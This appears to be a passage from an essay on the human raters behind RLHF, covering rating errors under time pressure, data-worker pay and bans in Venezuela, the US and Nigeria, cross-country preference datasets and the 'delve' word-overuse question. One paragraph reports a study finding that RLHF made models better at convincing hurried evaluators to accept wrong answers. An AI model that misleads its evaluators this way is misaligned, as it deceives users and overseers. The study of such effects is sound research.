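The effect of pressure on RLHF depends largely on the kind of mistake it causes. Suppose annotators prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time when they are careful, but hurry makes them choose at random on a fifth of the items. The better answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the comparisons. Under the comparison formula, the gap between the answers' scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. The reward model's predictions become less confident, but it still ranks the answers correctly, and more data would help.

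Now suppose that hurry has a direction. One answer is correct but plain, and the other is wrong but sounds convincing. Careful annotators choose the correct answer 80% of the time. Annotators without time to check choose it only 30% of the time. If q is the share of hurried ratings, the correct answer wins with probability

0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.8 − 0.5q

This falls below one half once q passes 0.6. Above that value, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer higher, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions only makes that result more certain. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a consistent bias is worse than carelessness.

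Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, listed limited time, attention and care among the causes of bad ratings, and noted that evaluators paid per example have an incentive to cut corners. They thought these mistakes were easier to address than the problem of judging work that is too difficult for people to evaluate.

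Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a related danger in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about long texts or solved programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

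This makes the second example more plausible, because it shows that training can favour answers that pass a short inspection. But it doesn't establish that low pay or tight deadlines caused the problem, because all the evaluators worked under time limits and the main comparison was between models before and after training. A controlled test like the one for instructions would work here too, varying the deadline, the pay or the threat of a ban instead.

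### The people who rate chat models

People who do this work for chat models have reported conditions like those in Venezuela. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. The respondents included chat model raters, search raters and content moderators, and the percentages combine all of them. The organisers spread the survey through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances.

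The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. That is far above any wage in Posada's interviews but low for the United States, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. About 31% had been suspended (given elsewhere in the text as "nearly a quarter"), and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. But many respondents valued the flexible hours and remote work, particularly those with disabilities or caring for children, and would stay if pay and conditions improved.

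Among the 69% of respondents whose employers set an average time for each task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. Difficult tasks might then go to the workers most willing to guess, although the survey did not track what happened to those tasks.

Some of the interviews concern chat models directly. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for this kind of work, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On another project, workers had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and were paid nothing if they failed. This rule favours quick, familiar attacks over subtle ones that might teach the developer more. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip answers that required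 expertise they lacked and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater following this policy in good faith could give a high rating to a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

Bans and unpaid balances have also persisted. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) investigated Mindrift, a Toloka subsidiary whose "AI tutors" correct and improve chat models' answers. Mindrift pays for each task completed accurately, and workers reported going weeks or months without tasks. Blessing, a Nigerian tutor, spent nearly three months on tests before she could start. Mindrift later blocked her account with about $140 in it and never told her which rule she had broken. She still described herself as "one of the lucky ones". Mindrift said that the supply of tasks varied with demand and that it needed a large pool of workers because most worked only a few hours a week.

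The workforce is also becoming more specialised. Hendrix wrote in the introduction to his November 2026 interview with Posada that gig-style terms were spreading "even to doctors and lawyers". These terms may affect them differently, though. A doctor with a hospital salary who rates medical answers in the evenings can risk disputing an instruction or losing an account. If dependence on the platform makes workers give the expected answer, developers would need to know how much of an annotator's income comes from the platform, as well as what it pays per hour.

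## Where annotators live and whether it changes the model

How much a data worker depends on a platform varies by country. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, found that data work was the main source of income for 75% of the Venezuelans they surveyed, compared with 31% of Argentines and 34% of Brazilians. An annotator's country therefore affects what she risks by disagreeing with a requester. It may also affect which answers she prefers, and some people think this influence is visible in ChatGPT's vocabulary.

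### Why the work went to Venezuela

Posada chose to study Venezuela because of unexplained web traffic from the country. He told Hendrix that earlier research on online work had found a divide between North and South, with many workers in countries with strong outsourcing industries, such as India, the Philippines and Bangladesh. Those studies also counted freelance designers and programmers. At a conference in Paris, Florian Schmidt, who studies data labelling at HTW Dresden, presented traffic figures for data work alone. The pattern was similar, except that many visits came from Venezuela, and Schmidt did not know why. Posada was looking for a dissertation topic, spoke Spanish, and knew of almost no research on data workers in Latin America.

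Visits are a rough measure, since people also load a page to see whether any tasks have arrived, but registrations show a similar pattern. According to MIT Technology Review, an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had signed up to the platforms Hive Micro and Spare5 by mid-2018, making up 75% of each workforce. Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* gives a similar share for Scale AI in 2018. This is probably a mistake, because Scale AI only turned to Venezuela in 2019.

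Demand for labels came from the car industry. From 2017, German carmakers spent heavily on self-driving vehicles and wanted labels that were at least 99% accurate. Scale AI first looked for workers in the Philippines and Kenya, where wages were low and many people spoke English. Meanwhile, Venezuela's oil economy was collapsing and salaries in bolivars were losing their value, while the platforms paid in dollars. The state oil company had offered a job to Fuentes, the engineer whom Appen suspended, but by the time she graduated the salary no longer covered basic living costs. She did her platform work on a laptop that the government had issued to schoolchildren.

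Schmidt described the combination as "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure". The infrastructure was good only by comparison with other poor countries, since workers had to cope with power cuts, slow connections and old computers. Crime, and later the pandemic, also kept people at home. Equal Times' *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere* adds that Venezuela lacked the delivery and transport platforms that gave people work elsewhere.

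### Platform extractivism and the three-country study

Extractivism usually means an economy that exports oil, metals or crops while much of the profit goes abroad. Posada applies the idea to labour. He argues that inequalities between countries, which date back to colonial rule, allowed the platforms to target vulnerable people. On this account, Venezuela's crisis was a resource for the platforms, which had little reason to stay once the work became cheaper elsewhere.

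The word "targeted" only partly fits, because Venezuelans began signing up in large numbers before Scale AI had a programme for them. After its executives noticed, the company recruited aggressively, with referral codes and a social media campaign that led people to expect good money. It described Remotasks Plus as a way to help Venezuelans through hardship. The platforms did not cause the crisis or recruit the first workers, but at least one based a business plan on the crisis and the influx of workers.

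Tubaro and colleagues offer a way to test the explanation, because they put the same questionnaire to workers in three countries with different economies.

| Tubaro and colleagues | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers surveyed | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| Data work is main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Earnings go on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
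| Average monthly earnings | $83 | $112 | $70 |

Argentina is the most useful comparison with Venezuela, since high inflation and a shortage of dollars made dollar pay attractive in both countries. In 2022, a dollar fetched about twice as many pesos on Argentina's parallel markets as at the official rate. But most Argentine workers put their platform earnings into savings. The average registered employee earned $614 a month, and data work could not compete with that as a full-time job. Local wages were much lower in Venezuela, where the average was $138, too little to buy a household's basic food.

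Brazil had a more stable economy and still supplied many workers. Most were women, often mothers or people without enough paid work, who could fit tasks around care at home. This supports the part of Posada's thesis about inequality more than the part about crisis. It also suggests that platforms can find cheap labour in countries whose economies have not collapsed.

The comparison has limits. The researchers recruited through Microworkers, a platform that also offers jobs such as liking and sharing clients' posts, and they surveyed Brazilians later than the others. They do not treat the samples as representative. They also have ties to Posada, who has written with Tubaro and calls Casilli his mentor. Their figures cover workers' incomes. Calculating how much value the platforms extracted would also require data on what clients paid for the same tasks and what the platforms spent on software,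 checking and management.

Tubaro and colleagues describe a different loss, which they call a "virtual brain drain". Many of the Venezuelans had degrees in engineering or computing but spent their days on repetitive tasks for foreign clients. They used their skills mainly to get around obstacles, by writing bits of code to speed up a task or researching clients to learn what they expected.

### From street scenes to specialist judgement

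By 2025, Fuentes was working for five platforms from Medellín and earning 5 to 25 cents a task. "Every year, there have been fewer tasks," she said in a passage reprinted in *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025). Workers and researchers told Rest of World that generative AI had made such jobs scarce and poorly paid. *Venezuela*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article that draws on the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, similarly reports that companies need less simple labelling because models can produce some of their own training data, and that they are moving their spending to specialised evaluation.

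Generative AI cannot fully explain the loss of work. Fuentes had already seen tasks on Appen become scarcer as more workers joined soon after the pandemic began, well before ChatGPT. Platforms also leave countries for other reasons. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, a report for the news agency AFP, Kenyan workers told Rojas (2025) that Remotasks suddenly cut them off in March 2024. Its parent company said it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but that it had closed accounts because workers broke its rules.

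The newer work pays far better. Scale AI's platform Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay, or programming in Spanish. Fuentes would have to finish 120 tasks an hour at 25 cents each to earn $30. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for the most sought-after professionals.

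These rates are poor guides to typical income because an advertised maximum doesn't guarantee any hours. A researcher writing for ADM+S, an Australian research centre, says specialist work in rich countries pays A$400 to A$800 an hour but is rare and hard to get. Most of the workers interviewed did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects, for as little as A$6 a day.

Many Venezuelan data workers have degrees, so education alone does not explain who gets the better work. Clients also reserve some of the best-paid tasks for people who live in particular countries or speak particular languages. Some workers disguise their location to get these tasks, so a developer comparing annotators by country should be wary of relying on a platform's location records.

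Rest of World said in its headline that AI was replacing Venezuelan workers. In 2026 it published an opinion piece by Posada titled "AI isn't replacing your job. It's turning it into low-paid gig work". The two headlines can be reconciled, because Fuentes can lose image tasks to a model while a biologist who once had a salaried job is paid by the hour to correct that model's answers.

### What annotators in different countries prefer

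People hired for their knowledge of Malay or Spanish might also bring local values to the work. OpenAI's InstructGPT project already had an international workforce. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The rest came from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe, at about 5% each, or one person per country. This sample is too small to infer national preferences from. OpenAI had also chosen its contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, which would tend to screen out any national differences that mattered.

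Researchers have since built datasets to look for such differences. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to mirror the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from a chat model, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, some about anything they liked and others about values or controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, they scored answers from up to four models on a scale from 1 to 100.

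The ranking of the models changed with the people in the sample, so a developer who asked only Americans could pick a different model from one who asked a wider group. But participants wrote their own prompts, so differences between countries partly reflect what people asked about. Nearly all the conversations were in English, and the participants were online survey workers, who may differ less from country to country than the general population does.

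*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues at Meta, covers fewer countries in more depth. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that people's preferences varied considerably more than the answers of 21 leading models. They then released Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons, many in languages other than English, by annotators from the same five countries.

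Together these studies give good reason to doubt that everyone wants the same answers, but they are weaker evidence that people within a country do. Two Brazilians may disagree about religion or family duty as sharply as a Brazilian and an Italian do, and a dataset with one average per country would hide this.

### "Delve" and the route from rater to model

Differences between annotators matter to users only if they still affect the model after training. The best-known claim that they do is about the word "delve", which ChatGPT used so often that readers took it as a sign of machine writing. In April 2024, Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that outsourced feedback might be the cause. "Delve" is more common in the business English of Nigeria and some other African countries, and AI companies hire workers in Africa. If those workers rewarded their own kind of English, the model would have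 learned it.

The mechanism could work even if such workers were a minority. Suppose two answers differ only in that answer A says "delve" and answer B says "look". Most annotators slightly prefer B and choose A 45% of the time. A second group chooses A 75% of the time and supplies a fifth of the ratings. The overall share for A is then

0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.51

The gap between the answers' scores is ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20, without the second group and about 0.04 with it. Suppose the penalty weight β is 0.1, as in the example of the five annotators, and the model started out using both answers equally often. Ideal training would then make it choose "delve" about 12% of the time without the second group and 60% with it. The numbers are invented, but a fifth of the workforce could plausibly change a model's style when the others have only a weak preference.

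There is little historical evidence for the African explanation. InstructGPT's survey lists one Zimbabwean and no Nigerians, though OpenAI may have used a different workforce for ChatGPT. The Kenyan workers whom *Time* magazine described in 2023 labelled violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train a filter, and such labels don't train a model to prefer one synonym over another.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University identified 21 words that had become much more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were using language models. They found no evidence that the models' architecture or original training text explained why the models overused these words. Comparisons between models were consistent with a role for human feedback. In an online experiment, however, participants seemed to react differently to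 "delve" than to the other words. The word's reputation may have put them off by then, in which case the experiment is weak evidence of how annotators saw it before ChatGPT was famous.

Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), makes a stronger case that human feedback in general contributes to word overuse. Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama to find words that a model may favour because of feedback training. They then imitated that training by asking people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. Participants systematically preferred the versions with them, so annotators' tastes could well have produced some of the overused vocabulary.

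Blaming annotators in Africa would require further evidence that they favour "delve" more than other annotators do, and that they rated enough of ChatGPT's answers to matter. Posada's work with Miceli suggests another possibility. A worker in Nairobi might choose the more formal answer because she expects an American client to find it professional, even if she would never write that way herself. The model would then be learning her guess about what the client wants, and hiring someone from another country might not change that.

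### Room for local judgement

PRISM and Community Alignment show that a wider range of people can bring a wider range of preferences, but data workers in two other studies were learning to judge as somebody else would. The Latin American workers in Miceli and Posada's study applied American racial categories and marked Spanish as a foreign language. The Venezuelans interviewed by Tubaro and colleagues researched their clients to meet the clients' expectations.

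The simplest explanation is that the workers were answering different questions. PRISM's participants scored answers by their own judgement, whereas a platform worker normally has to predict what the requester will accept. If this is right, a company could hire annotators in 50 countries and still get one set of values, because they would all be applying the same instructions. Neither dataset proves this, because the same people would have to rate the same answers twice, once under a company's guidelines and once by their own judgement. If the instructions are responsible, the differences between countries should be smaller under the guidelines.

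Zhang and colleagues found another problem that better instructions would not fix. Annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown, and models tend to produce similar ones. Suppose a model recommends putting family duty first in 2% of its answers to a question about caring for a parent. If a developer draws two answers independently, exactly one will take that view in about 4% of pairs (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). In the other 96%, an annotator who believes in family duty cannot express that view through her choice. Gonzalo, the Workerhub worker, faced much the same limit with his fixed menu of labels.

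As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues tested prompting the model for a set of deliberately different answers, and alignment methods then learned varied preferences much better. This is an important addition to Posada's argument because it means that requesters can narrow the feedback without writing any restrictive rules, just by offering annotators two versions of the same opinion.

Even varied answers from free annotators can end up as one compromise if the developer pools them in a single reward model. One alternative is to let the scores depend on the group, c, to which the annotator belongs:

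P(A preferred to B by group c) = σ(r_A(c) − r_B(c))

The developer could then see that Indian and French annotators disagree, instead of recording a weak preference that neither group holds. Someone would still have to decide whose score to use for an Indian user in France, or whether to use nationality at all. Asking the user is often better than guessing from her location.

Much of the feedback that companies buy abroad has a narrower purpose. A developer can pay a Malay speaker on Outlier to check whether an answer is correct, natural Malay, and she can do this well while applying an American company's view of what the answer should recommend. To learn whether the advice makes sense in Malaysia, the developer would also have to ask her that, and accept an answer it had not anticipated in its guidelines.
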